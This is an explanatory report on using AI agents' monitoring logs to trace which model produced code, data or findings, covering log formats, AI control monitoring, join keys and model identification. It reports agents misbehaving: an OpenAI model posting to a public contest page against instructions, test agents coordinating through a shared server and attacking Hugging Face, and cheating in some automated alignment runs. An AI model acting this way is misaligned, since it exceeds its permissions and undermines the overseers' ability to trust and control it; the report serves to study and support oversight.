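# Using AI agents' monitoring logs to trace which model produced a piece of work

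## What agent monitoring logs contain and what tracing lineage requires

An AI agent is a language model that works through software tools. The model writes an instruction, such as a command to run a program. The software carries it out and returns the result, which the model reads before writing its next instruction. AI companies now give agents much of their own research to do. They also log what the agents do so that monitors (usually other AI models, sometimes people) can check for misbehavior. These logs might also show, perhaps years later, which model produced a piece of research and what people and other agents built from it.

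A developer would need to trace a model's work if it lost confidence in the model after that work had already spread. A manufacturer that discovers a faulty component can use its records to find every product that contains it. An AI developer would have to look for code, datasets and conclusions, which people copy, edit and repeat without recording where they came from.

### A run and its log

A run is one continuous execution of an agent on a task, from the first prompt to the last action. Its trajectory log stores the prompts, the model's outputs, the tool calls (the model's instructions to the software) and the tool results. If the developer keeps it, the log also includes the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers.

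*Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, from Harbor, a toolkit for running agents, describes one published format that works for several coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The extract below follows its pattern. It comes from R1, an invented run in which a model, M, has to write a scoring script for a test of another model's honesty.

| Entry | Time | Source | Contents |
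|---|---|---|---|
| Header | | software | Session R1; agent name and version; model name "M" |
| Step 1 | 09:00:00 | user | Prompt: write a script that scores the answers for honesty, run it, report the result |
| Step 2 | 09:00:14 | agent | Chain of thought: scoring requires an answer key, so look for one. Call 1: list the files in the project folder. Result of call 1: two file names |
| Step 3 | 09:03:40 | agent | Call 2: save a file named score.py, followed by its 120 lines. Result of call 2: file created |
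| Step 4 | 09:05:02 | agent | Call 3: run score.py. Result of call 3: two printed lines of averages |
| Step 5 | 09:06:30 | agent | Closing message: the tested model answers long questions less honestly than short ones |

Each tool call has its own identifier, which the result repeats, so a reader can match results to calls. Step 3 matters most for lineage because M had to write out the file's contents in the call to save it, so the log contains all 120 lines of score.py and the time M wrote them. The log records less about files that a script creates. If the script M ran in step 4 also saved a table with the score of every answer, the log would contain the command and the two printed lines but not the table, which would exist only on disk.

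Go (2026), the programming-language project, publishes code for reading a newer version of the same format. Logs in this version always include the agent's name and version, but may omit the model's name, both in the header and at each step. Some fields point to the logs of sub-agents (helpers that the main agent starts) or to a later log that continues the run. The format has no dedicated field for the files a run created or the material that went into them, though a developer could put such details into its open-ended extra fields. A second format, described in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, has even fewer required fields. Every message needs a role and a text, but the model's name, the time and the reasoning are optional.

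Developers may still fill in an optional field, but making it optional suggests that the designers had uses other than tracing in mind. Harbor lists debugging, visualization and model training as uses of its format, but not identifying which model wrote a file years earlier.

### Why developers keep full logs

AI control is a family of safety measures meant to work even if the model is untrustworthy. A developer that practices it limits what the model can access and monitors what the model does, rather than relying on training to have given the model good aims. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring, alignment and security measures as safeguards. Monitoring and security measures are forms of control. They are meant to back up alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

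Monitoring an agent requires looking at more than its final answer or individual actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published after a limited internal trial of a model built for very long tasks, explains that each step of a run can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company therefore built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory. Such a monitor needs the full sequence, so prompts, actions, results and available reasoning are all worth recording.

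OpenAI had already described a system of this kind in March 2026, and IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reported the figures. The system covered more than 99.9 percent of the traffic from coding agents inside the company, and the rest came mainly from bespoke or local setups. Over five months the monitor, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed tens of millions of trajectories. Its latest version finished each review within 30 minutes of the end of a session. The monitor received the full conversation: messages from users, developers and the assistant, chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them tests by OpenAI's staff. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI said it could not yet say with confidence how much misbehavior the monitor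 missed.

The figure of more than 99.9 percent covers only internal coding traffic, and models also use tools elsewhere. In August OpenAI wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments of its most advanced models and on their reinforcement learning runs (training in which a model earns rewards for success), and had not monitored every training run or every use of a model with tools. It then widened the requirement to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as its model Sol, and to every use of tools by the newer Astra. OpenAI put the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power that the monitored models use. A developer that already does this monitoring for safety has done part of the work of building a lineage record, which is much of the appeal of reusing the logs.

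These numbers measure how much monitors review, so they don't show how much lineage a developer could recover. A developer can keep a log that no monitor reads, or delete a log an hour after a monitor has passed it. The retention period (how long a developer keeps a log before deleting it) therefore matters as much as coverage.

The other caution is that a developer interested only in misbehavior has the least reason to keep the uneventful transcripts that lineage work depends on. With 1,000 alerts across "tens of millions" of conversations, at most one conversation in 10,000 would be flagged. R1 would almost certainly not be flagged, since nothing in it looks wrong.

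### What research agents produce

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the agent Codex accounts for 99.8 percent of weekly output tokens (the word fragments in which models write) at the company. Agent logs are therefore the right place to start looking. Volume is a poor guide to importance, though, since one sentence pasted from a chat window into a planning document may matter more than a thousand lines of code.

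For research, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor by mid-August 2026, taking a workday as eight hours. The company sorted the agents' work into phases such as design, building code and datasets, running training and evaluations, analyzing experiments, and communicating findings. Use grew in every category between January and August, though high-level planning remained a minimal share. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, so a given result is often the work of both people and agents.

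Anthropic's automated alignment researchers are a more detailed example of the records such agents produce. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that search for training methods to reduce faults in other models, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user even when the user is wrong). Four "librarian" agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, first write a shared survey of the literature. Five researcher agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work on one fault in parallel. In each round, an agent picks a method and writes a short paper about it before it has any results. It also writes the code and the recipe for the training data. Once a monitor has approved the code, the agent trains a small target model for about 30 minutes. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the result is posted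 to a shared forum with a snapshot of the code.

Across ten faults, the agents produced 1,601 methods, each with its own paper. On every fault, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The target models were small, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, but other researchers could well want to use the results. After each run, a monitor also scanned the whole trajectory, including the chain of thought, for signs of cheating, and a second review confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4 percent. The project therefore had complete transcripts to check for cheating and artifacts worth tracing to the model that produced them.

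The agents also borrowed from one another through the forum, which is designed to let them extend their peers' code. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the agents achieved 17.1 percent of the possible improvement, down from 23.3 percent. The researchers ran each condition only once and call the result suggestive. If the effect is real, a winning method depends partly on other runs, so the log of the winning run alone would give an incomplete account of the method's origin.

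In a further, early experiment, one model's work helped shape another model's weights. Claude Sonnet 5 assembled about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. Training on them brought an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 (a copy of the model's weights saved during training) to 65 percent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 percent for the released model. If Sonnet 5 had turned out to be unreliable, the people responsible for that checkpoint would have wanted to know where its training data came from.

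### Provenance, lineage and the running example

An artifact here means anything a run leaves behind that others can use: code, a dataset, a trained model, a finding, or a document. Its provenance is the record of who or what made it, when, and from which inputs. Its lineage is the chain of provenance links that connects it to its sources and to anything people or agents later built from it. Each link, called a dependency edge, records that one step or artifact used the output of an earlier one.

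Provenance requires more than a log in time order. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which reviews 71 works, represents a run as a graph that joins things, such as files and messages, to events, such as tool calls. The graph is based partly on the general provenance model of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's standards body. By design, it has no link that means only "came after". In R1, M listed the folder at step 2 and wrote the script at step 3, but the order of the entries does not establish that the listing shaped the script. A log can directly show that a tool call used one file and generated another, but someone has to judge whether the outcome would have been different without the first file, by replaying the run or using a comparable test.

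Wang and colleagues define this graph for one agent run. The lineage of a research artifact usually includes several runs, along with edits that people make between runs and that no trajectory log captures. The running example includes both multiple runs and unlogged human edits.

In run R1, model M writes a 120-line script, score.py, for the honesty evaluation and reports its conclusion about long questions. An engineer then rewrites 30 of the lines. In run R2, another model, N, applies score.py to 50,000 training examples and keeps 40,000. The developer trains C, a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories), on those 40,000. A staff memo repeats R1's conclusion without citing the run. Later, the developer stops trusting M.

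The monitor for R1 only had to determine whether the run misbehaved, which it could do from a single log soon after the run ended. If it found nothing wrong, that verdict is of limited help once M comes under suspicion, because the monitor may have missed a slight flaw in score.py and because the verdict covers R1, not what R1 produced. The developer now has three other questions.

To find out who made score.py, an investigator has to trace the file back to R1, and R1 back to the model M. The investigator should also find that 30 of the file's 120 lines are now the engineer's.

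To find out what else model M made, the investigator needs a list of every run that used M and everything those runs produced. R1 is one entry on that list, which may be very long.

Tracing lineage requires finding what others built on a piece of work. Here, score.py leads to the reduced dataset and to C, and R1's conclusion leads to the memo. Even if N is entirely trustworthy and R2 has no faults, C still learned from examples that M's code helped select. Searching the logs for runs by M would not find C.

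A real chain of this kind came to light in 2026 because people cited their source. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI reported that one of its internal models found a better way to lower the learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training) and posted the result on the contest's public page, although it was instructed to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. One of the six came from Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which the company Prime Intellect was evaluating on the contest. OpenAI's logs could have established where the idea began, but it was citations that connected the six later records to it. The memo in the example has no citations.

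### The argument for double use in six premises

The argument for using control logs to trace lineage as well is that a developer could answer all three lineage questions from logs it already keeps. That is possible only if six things are true.

1. An investigator can match an artifact to the run that produced it. For score.py, this means finding R1 from a file that someone has since edited.
2. An investigator can match the run to a model. The model identifier, the name under which a log records the model that the agent called, has to lead to the particular checkpoint that was running.
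3. An investigator can recover the dependencies between outputs: that R2 used score.py, that C learned from what R2 kept, that the memo took its claim from R1.
4. The record is complete and true. No relevant run is missing from it, and nobody, M included, has altered or falsified the entries.
5. An investigator can search the record, which may hold tens of millions of logs, and find the few that bear on the case.
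6. The developer can keep the record for long enough at an acceptable cost to its budget and to the privacy of the people whose words the logs contain.

How much each premise matters depends on the question. Finding which model wrote score.py requires matching the file to a run and the run to a model, and one surviving log may be enough. If that log is gone, the search finds nothing, and the investigator at least knows that the origin is unknown. A list of everything M made is much more vulnerable to gaps, because a missing run shortens the list without any sign that it is incomplete. A list of what others built on score.py has the same problem, and some of the links, such as the one to the memo, may never have been logged.

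The premises are also hard to satisfy together, because a longer retention period makes the record more complete but also larger to search and more intrusive to keep. A developer might avoid some of this conflict with instrumentation, meaning code added to the agent system that records provenance links during the run. When M saved score.py, such code could have written an attribution record, a short entry linking those 120 lines to R1 and M without including the transcript. These entries would take little space and be easy to search. But someone has to set up the instrumentation before the run, and the developer in the example becomes interested in M's work only afterwards, when it may have only the monitoring logs.

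## Matching an artifact to the run that produced it

To find out where score.py came from, an investigator may have to match it to one log among perhaps millions. This requires a piece of information that can be found for both the file and the log, which database engineers call a join key. There are four main candidates: the file's path combined with the time it was saved, the identifier of the commit that added it, a hash of its contents, and distinctive text inside it.

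### Join keys and how they fail

The path and time are the easiest to check. R1's log shows M saving a file named score.py at 09:03:40, so a file of that name saved at that moment probably came from R1. But different runs often save files at the same path, for example when a developer starts every agent in a fresh copy of the same folder. Copying a file can also change its time on disk. Git, which most programmers use to keep successive versions of their code, stores a time with each commit (a saved set of changes), but *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) points out that people can set this time to anything they like, either when they make the commit or when they rewrite the project's history.

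A commit identifier is more exact. Git computes it from the contents of the commit, its author, its time and the commit before it. If an agent makes the commit itself, Git normally prints the start of the identifier in the tool result, so the log links directly to the code. M never made a commit in R1. The engineer did so later, so the identifier isn't in R1's log. Identifiers also change when people tidy up a project's history by squashing, which merges several commits into one, or rebasing, which replays commits on top of a newer version of the project.

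Some agents also identify themselves in their commits. Claude Code adds a line naming Claude as co-author, and *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) counted 7,786,771 commits with that line over 13 months. The line includes a model identifier, so it can connect code to a model without a log. But it doesn't identify the run, and a person can delete it. The study discarded 1.6 million commits that had no author login, mostly from bots or squashing.

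A hash is a short string computed from a text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single character almost always gives a different one. Investigators can therefore use hashes to find exact copies, even ones that were renamed or moved to another folder, but not a copy with an extra space. Even if nobody stored a hash during R1, an investigator can compute one years later from the 120 lines in the log.

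Searching for distinctive text, such as an odd function name or an unusual error message, still works after much more editing. But a match doesn't prove authorship. If N opened score.py before using it in R2, then R2's log contains the same 120 lines. The investigator can usually tell the two runs apart, because the text appears in a tool call in R1, where M wrote it, and in a tool result in R2, where N read it. Ordinary code is harder to trace, since hundreds of runs may have written the same ten lines for opening a file.

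The keys fail under different conditions, so an investigator would normally try several.

| What happened to the file | Path and time | Commit identifier | Content hash | Distinctive text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A formatting tool changed its layout | Path works | Leads to the reformatting commit | Fails | Usually works |
| Someone copied it to another project | Fails | Fails | Works | Works, but may also lead to the copier's run |
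| The engineer rewrote 30 of 120 lines | Path works | Works for the other 90 | Fails | Works if the text is in the other 90 |
| Someone squashed its commits | Path works | Fails | Works | Works |
| A script wrote it | Works if the log names the file | Works if the agent made the commit | Fails if the log lacks the contents | Works for text that was in the script |

The last row may matter more than it seems to. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. More than 45 percent of the agents' tool calls were shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), mostly for handling files and running Git. Many of these commands only read files, but others rewrite a file without displaying the result. An investigator could try to recover the missing contents by running the command again,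 but would need the same input files and probably the same software versions.

### The Agent Trace specification

Instrumentation can spare an investigator much of this work. *Agent Trace* (2026), from the coding-tool company Cursor, is a proposed standard for attribution records. Cursor published version 0.1.0, dated January 2026, as a request for comments. Supporters include Cloudflare, Vercel and Google's Jules, according to an announcement by Cognition, also a supporter, that is likewise titled *Agent Trace* (2026). The specification is clearly an early draft, because its formal rules accept only two-part version numbers such as "1.0", and its own examples, marked "0.1.0", would fail a strict check.

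Each trace record must have a version, an identifier, a time and a list of files. Every file has a path and a list of the conversations that contributed to it, a conversation being roughly what this report calls a run. Every conversation has one or more ranges of lines. The remaining fields are optional:

- a web link to the conversation;
- the contributor's type and, for an AI, a model identifier;
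- a hash for each range, to follow code that moves within or between files;
- a separate contributor for a range, for when one agent hands over to another;
- the tool that made the record, and the revision of the project (in Git, the commit identifier).

A contributor can be "human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown". "Mixed" covers both AI output that a person edited and human code that an AI edited. Cursor sets no threshold for how much editing turns "ai" into "mixed".

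To find who wrote line N of a file, the specification gives three steps:

1. Use the version-control system's "blame" command to find the revision that last changed line N.
2. Look up the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range in the record that contains line N.

The range belongs to a conversation, which links to the transcript. The line numbers in a record refer to the file at that revision. If someone has since added lines higher up, the investigator has to use the old line number, which Git can supply.

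Cognition links to the conversation instead of copying it because transcripts are too long to store beside the code. Links also help keep personal information out of the trace records. For lineage work, however, a link is useful only while somebody keeps the transcript it points to.

The format leaves several things that matter to an investigator up to whoever implements it. Cursor doesn't specify where to store the records, which could be in local files, notes attached to commits or a database. It expects projects to try different ways of handling rebases and merges, and says the results may influence later versions. The lack of a set method for rebases is a serious gap for Git users, because the second step of the lookup depends on an identifier that a rebase changes. Jujutsu, a newer version-control system, gives each change an identifier that survives a rebase, and a record can use that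 instead. Cursor says that code written to files by a script still counts as the agent's, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs.

The optional fields are also a problem, because a developer could follow the standard and still have no way to find the run. The shortest valid record in the specification has a path, the type "ai" and a range from line 1 to line 50, but no link, model or revision.

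The hash in Cursor's example is also rather short for a large archive. Its eight hexadecimal digits allow about 4.3 billion values, so with 50 million recorded ranges, about 1 percent of lookups for unrelated code would match by accident. The specification doesn't fix the type of hash, so a developer can choose a longer one.

### Tracing score.py before and after the edits

Suppose that before R1 began, the developer had installed a recorder that follows Agent Trace and fills in all the optional fields. The engineer first commits M's script unchanged, as commit A. The record for A lists lines 1 to 120, model M, a link to R1 and a hash of those lines. Blame returns A for every line, and the record for A leads to R1. If a colleague copies the script to another project, where commit A doesn't exist, the hash still matches.

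Then the engineer rewrites 30 lines and saves them as commit B. Blame now correctly attributes 90 lines to A and 30 to B. For the 30 lines, the investigator may find a record marked "human" or no record. A missing record is ambiguous, because the engineer could have typed the lines by hand or an agent could have written them without the recorder running. The hash covers all 120 lines, so it no longer matches the current file, but it still matches the version stored at A.

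This division depends on the engineer having committed M's version before editing it. If the engineer had edited it before the first commit, Git would attribute all 120 lines to one commit, and the recorder would have to separate the two authors itself. It might label the whole range "mixed", which would be accurate but of little use for finding out whether M or the engineer wrote the flawed line.

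Later cleanup can also undo the division. If somebody runs a formatting tool over the script, blame can return the formatting commit for every line the tool changed. Leith (2026), in *Between the Commits*, mentions that a standard method for tracing bugs has this known fault. Because the method relies on blame, it can mistake a commit that only reformats code for the origin of a bug. If the team squashes A and B into a single commit, D, blame returns D for all 120 lines. The record for A still exists, but it refers to a commit that is no longer in the project's history.

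The ordinary monitoring log is more robust here. It contains the text that M wrote, so the investigator can compare it with the current script line by line and find that 90 lines match. Squashing and copying don't affect this comparison, and a program that ignores layout can handle most reformatting. The investigator must find R1 first, probably by searching for a distinctive line, and the comparison works only because M put the script's contents in a tool call. For score.py, the first premise holds even without instrumentation, as long as R1's log survives and the engineer's edits have left enough of M's text to search for.

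### Tracing messages after the Hugging Face attack

The best evidence on matching at scale comes from a security incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared server from which they installed software. About 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI afterwards let two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

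The team had two main datasets. The first was a copy of the improvised message board, with 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the team put the total at more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording the actions and chain of thought from a single agent's run. A message on the board is an artifact in the sense used here, so tracing messages back to transcripts directly tests the first premise.

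To see how complete the transcripts were, the team randomly sampled 100 messages, excluding files, from July 7 to July 13. An AI agent then searched the transcripts for the exact point where some agent had written each message, and tried other methods if the first search failed.

| Result of the search | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the tool call that wrote the message | 93 |
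| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

METR concluded from these counts that the agents in the dataset were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, since the search found the responsible agent for 99 of the 100 messages. It also concluded that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90 percent of the activity, because many of them lacked part of what the agent did, usually after a reset or because the transcript ended early. The first figure is the relevant one for identifying which run produced a message, and the second is relevant for seeing how the agent came to write it, which also requires the missing passages.

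With a sample of 100, a count of 93 is compatible with a true share of about 86 to 97 percent. METR also estimated by a separate method that resets had removed 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity after they found the board, which fits the lower of its two figures.

One of the untraced actions illustrates the problem with scripts. An agent had started a background process that posted a message whenever a certain archiving program ran. The transcript contains the call that started the process, but the message appeared hours later, after the transcript's last entry. Someone reading the log could work out which agent was responsible for the message, but wouldn't find an entry in which the agent wrote it.

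The team had done much worse with an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In another sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only 3 of those to their authors. OpenAI traced 6 with a more detailed search. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 percent of them. Most of the runs that had written these messages weren't in the collection, though the messages were no harder to match than before. The rise from 3 to 6 suggests that the search caused some of the other failures. Failing to match an artifact therefore doesn't show that no agent wrote it.

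Timing was at first weak evidence for matching an artifact to a run, because the transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The team estimated the missing times from points where a transcript showed the time, for instance because an agent had asked the computer for the date. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from the rest. The median error was about 12 seconds and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The test drew more heavily on stretches where known times were close together, so errors elsewhere may be larger.

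These results are encouraging, but message boards are a favorable case for matching. The agents usually wrote each message in a tool call, so the same text appeared in the transcript and on the board. METR found no sign that anyone had successfully edited a message afterwards. Many messages also contained the sending agent's made-up name, which is very distinctive. All the messages came from a single week, and the team knew where the agents had posted them.

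Research code has few of these advantages. The investigator may be looking at score.py two years later, after several people have changed it, in a project that also contains code from hundreds of other runs. The sample also left out files, which are much more like score.py than short messages are. Agents had split the files on the board into hundreds or thousands of encoded fragments, which the team had to reassemble to read them. So it is better to treat the 93 percent as an estimate of how often matching works when the text is unchanged and the right logs are in the collection.

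### Matching transcripts to code that people have edited

Work on coding assistants gives a better idea of the effects of human editing. The developers in Baumann and colleagues' dataset had installed Entire, a free tool that saves each session with a coding agent and links it to the project's commits. So they had chosen to record this connection, which an investigator would otherwise have to reconstruct.

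Even so, the researchers could attribute committed lines unambiguously in only 47.7 percent of sessions. One session may lead to several commits, and several sessions may contribute to one commit. The 47.7 percent figure isn't directly comparable to METR's 93 percent, and the other sessions may still have had a known connection to the code. An investigator would often know that some lines came from one of three sessions, but not which one. That may be enough to identify the model if all three sessions used the same one.

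To find out how much agent-written code people kept, Baumann and colleagues started from the version of each file before the session. They replayed every tool call that modified the file, in order, and labeled each line as old or written by the agent. Then they compared the result with what the developer committed. Of the lines the agents produced, 59.4 percent reached a commit. The agent later replaced the others, or the developer changed or discarded them. Anyone with full logs could use the same method on score.py, though Baumann and colleagues warn that it can go wrong when a person and an agent edit the same file at once.

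The method counts a line as gone if the developer moves it to another file or rewrites it. That could hide a lot of an agent's influence, so the researchers examined 100 deletions of agent-written code by hand. In 92 cases the code didn't reappear in any form. In 4 it came back with few changes, and in another 4 the committed code bore some resemblance to the agent's draft. Comparing lines therefore seems to miss little reuse of deleted code, at least within the same commit. The audit doesn't cover what happens to the code over the following years. The sample consists of early adopters working on public projects, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from Entire's own code, so a company's internal research could look quite different.

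Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, found another problem with the same kind of records. When a developer makes a commit, the recorder links it to every session open in the project at the time. One of these may be a side conversation unrelated to the code. The researchers wanted to turn real coding work into test tasks, so they had to remove the false links. They gave a language model each transcript along with the committed changes, and kept a session only if the model could cite specific events in the transcript that led to those changes. They then grouped the remaining sessions and commits into episodes, each with a single goal. About 14 percent of the resulting tasks involved more than one session.

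In an audit of tasks built from a company's private records, the engineers who had written the original code endorsed over 94 percent of the episodes. This is good evidence that a model can sort relevant sessions from irrelevant ones, as an investigator would need to do if only rough timing linked the sessions to the work. But the researchers had excluded changes of fewer than 100 or more than 5,000 lines, and work they couldn't easily test. The engineer's 30-line edit would be too small to qualify as a task of its own.

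Matching is easier if no human touches the code. Leith published the complete history of a 21,000-line program written by Claude, including 210 commits and transcripts of all 25 sessions. Leith's tool divides the program into small blocks and uses Git's record of line changes to follow each block back through its history, even across renamed files. The tool initially missed cases where someone moved only part of a file. Leith fixed this with a mechanical rule instead of asking a model to judge, so that the results would be reproducible. The transcripts also contain code that was never committed. Tests caught a real error in 14.3 percent of the cases where Claude generated code, and Claude corrected these errors before committing. An investigator comparing a finished file with a log should therefore expect to find several drafts, and has to replay the edits to know which one ended up in the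 file.

If the log is gone, the remaining clue is style. *Agent or Human?* (2026) found that the typical Claude Code commit message was 73 words long, compared with 10 for human commits in the same projects. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) used 41 such features to tell five coding agents apart in 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a project). Its classifier scored 97.2 percent on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed and false identifications. Many of the features describe the messages and the way the agent packages its changes, so they wouldn't help with a bare copy of score.py. The classifier also identifies only the product, which isn't enough to establish which run or model produced the code. The example record in Agent Trace shows Cursor using one model from Anthropic and another from OpenAI in the same conversation.

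## Establishing which model was running

An investigator who has traced score.py to R1 still has to work out which model was running. R1's header contains the model name "M", but a model name in a log can refer to anything from a whole product to one exact set of weights. If the developer loses confidence in only one version of M, it needs to know whether that version wrote the script.

### What a model name refers to

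A company offers a model under a product name, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and may keep that name when it updates the model. An alias is a name that engineers redirect to whichever version they currently recommend, so agents that request "research-latest" may get one version this month and another the next. A checkpoint identifies a model more exactly because its weights no longer change.

The checkpoint doesn't fully determine how an agent behaves. Behavior also depends on the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's request), the tools, the sampling settings (which control how randomly the software picks each token) and the software that runs the model. Together with the weights, these make up the configuration.

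*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions two cases in which a log could have contained the correct model name and still been a poor guide to the model's behavior. Several companies host the open model Kimi K2, and some of their versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version in how they used tools. At Anthropic, a bug in the serving software went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented models from choosing the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

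The investigation of the Hugging Face attack involved several configurations of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off Sol's cyber classifiers, which screen for hacking, during the test that led to the attack. METR then used Sol to analyze the transcripts, ran into problems with the classifiers, and received access without them. For part of the analysis, METR used what it calls a "rail-free" version. A log entry of "GPT-5.6 Sol" wouldn't show which configuration was running.

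The system behind a model's name can also change while the name stays the same. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tested 189 commercial endpoints (addresses where customers' software reaches a model) every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes a year per endpoint at the provider Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes, but didn't try to separate changes to the weights from changes to hardware or software. Customers can only test for such changes from outside, while a developer that runs its own model can look up what it deployed if it kept a record.

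### When R1's log contains only an alias

Suppose that the model name in R1's header were "research-latest" instead of "M", and that R1 took place on May 12. The developer has two checkpoints of M, which it calls M-1 and M-2, and a dated table for the alias:

| "research-latest" led to | From | Until |
|---|---|---|
| M-1 | April 20, 14:00:00 | May 12, 09:04:30 |
| M-2 | May 12, 09:04:30 | June 3, 10:15:00 |

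The alias switched from M-1 to M-2 in the middle of the run. M-1 wrote score.py at 09:03:40, but M-2 ran the script at 09:05:02 and wrote the conclusion about long questions. If the developer later distrusts only M-2, the script still came from a trusted checkpoint, but the staff memo repeats a claim that M-2 made. A table with dates but no times would not have shown which model wrote the script or the conclusion.

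Even exact times may not identify the model, because a developer with many servers may update them gradually, so that for a while some calls reach M-1 and others M-2. To show which model answered a call during that period, the server that handled it has to record the checkpoint it was running.

Several models can also contribute to a run even if each alias keeps pointing to the same model. Routing software may send easy requests to a cheaper model, a fallback model may answer when the usual one is overloaded, or a sub-agent may run on a different model from the main agent. In R1, a sub-agent could have written the part of score.py that reads the answer files, and M could have copied it into the final version. METR's work also combined models. Agents running on Sol read the transcripts and picked out important messages, and a classifier running on GPT-5.6 Terra used their findings to sort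 messages by project.

To resolve an alias reliably, a developer therefore needs to store more than the model name in the header:

- a table of the checkpoints behind each alias, with the exact time of every change;
- the checkpoint that answered each call, including calls by sub-agents and calls that went to a fallback model;
- a hash of each checkpoint's weights, in the form in which the servers loaded them;
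- the parent of each checkpoint, meaning the checkpoint from which its training started;
- the system prompt, tool descriptions, sampling settings and software version for each run.

If an engineer saves new weights in the folder for M-1, the hash changes even though the name doesn't, so checking the hash can catch a mistake that a table would miss. Servers often load a compressed copy of the weights, which has a different hash from the original, so the developer also has to record which original the copy came from.

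### Comparing token probabilities

If the table is missing or doubtful, the text in the log is another way to identify the model. Rerunning R1's prompt on each candidate to see which one writes the same script rarely works, because models normally choose tokens partly at random.

Even with the randomness turned off, a model can give different answers to the same prompt. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the totals because of rounding. If two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always taking the most likely token, and produced 80 different outputs.

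Developers can make outputs repeatable if they plan ahead. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a setting that lets users request repeatable output for an individual call. *MarginGate* (2026) makes a small Llama model's output repeatable by rechecking the 18.56 percent of steps where the leading tokens are closest. This method works only when the software always picks the most likely token, and neither method can make an old run repeatable.

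It is more useful to give each candidate the logged text and calculate how likely it was to write each token, given everything before it. This requires no new writing. The model can process the whole text at once, which Karvonen and colleagues say is often three to five times faster than generating it. Suppose the investigator does this for three tokens of score.py:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Product |
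|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under M-1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Probability under M-2 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

These three tokens are eight times as likely under M-1 as under M-2. The second token doesn't affect this ratio, because both checkpoints give it the same probability. If the two checkpoints seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that M-1 wrote the text is 8/9, or about 89 percent. If M-2 was handling eight times as many calls that morning, the two checkpoints are equally likely to have written it.

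Longer texts can distinguish very similar checkpoints. If score.py has 1,200 tokens and they favor M-1 by an average factor of 1.01 per token, the combined ratio is 1.01 to the power of 1,200, or about 150,000 to 1.

An investigator should still be wary of such a large ratio. If the log lacks the system prompt, or the investigator assumes the wrong sampling settings, every probability may be off by more than 1 percent, and the errors may consistently favor the wrong checkpoint. The ratio also compares only the candidates the investigator included. If a fallback model wrote the script, the ratio will still favor either M-1 or M-2.

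When a run uses several models, each step needs a separate comparison. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes how a model that takes over partway through a conversation can look like the model it replaced. Judging the whole run by its general style could therefore miss the change.

### How accurate the checks are

Most research on this problem aims to catch companies that sell access to one model and secretly run another. An investigator could use the same methods on old logs, but the accuracy of the results depends on what the developer saved during the run.

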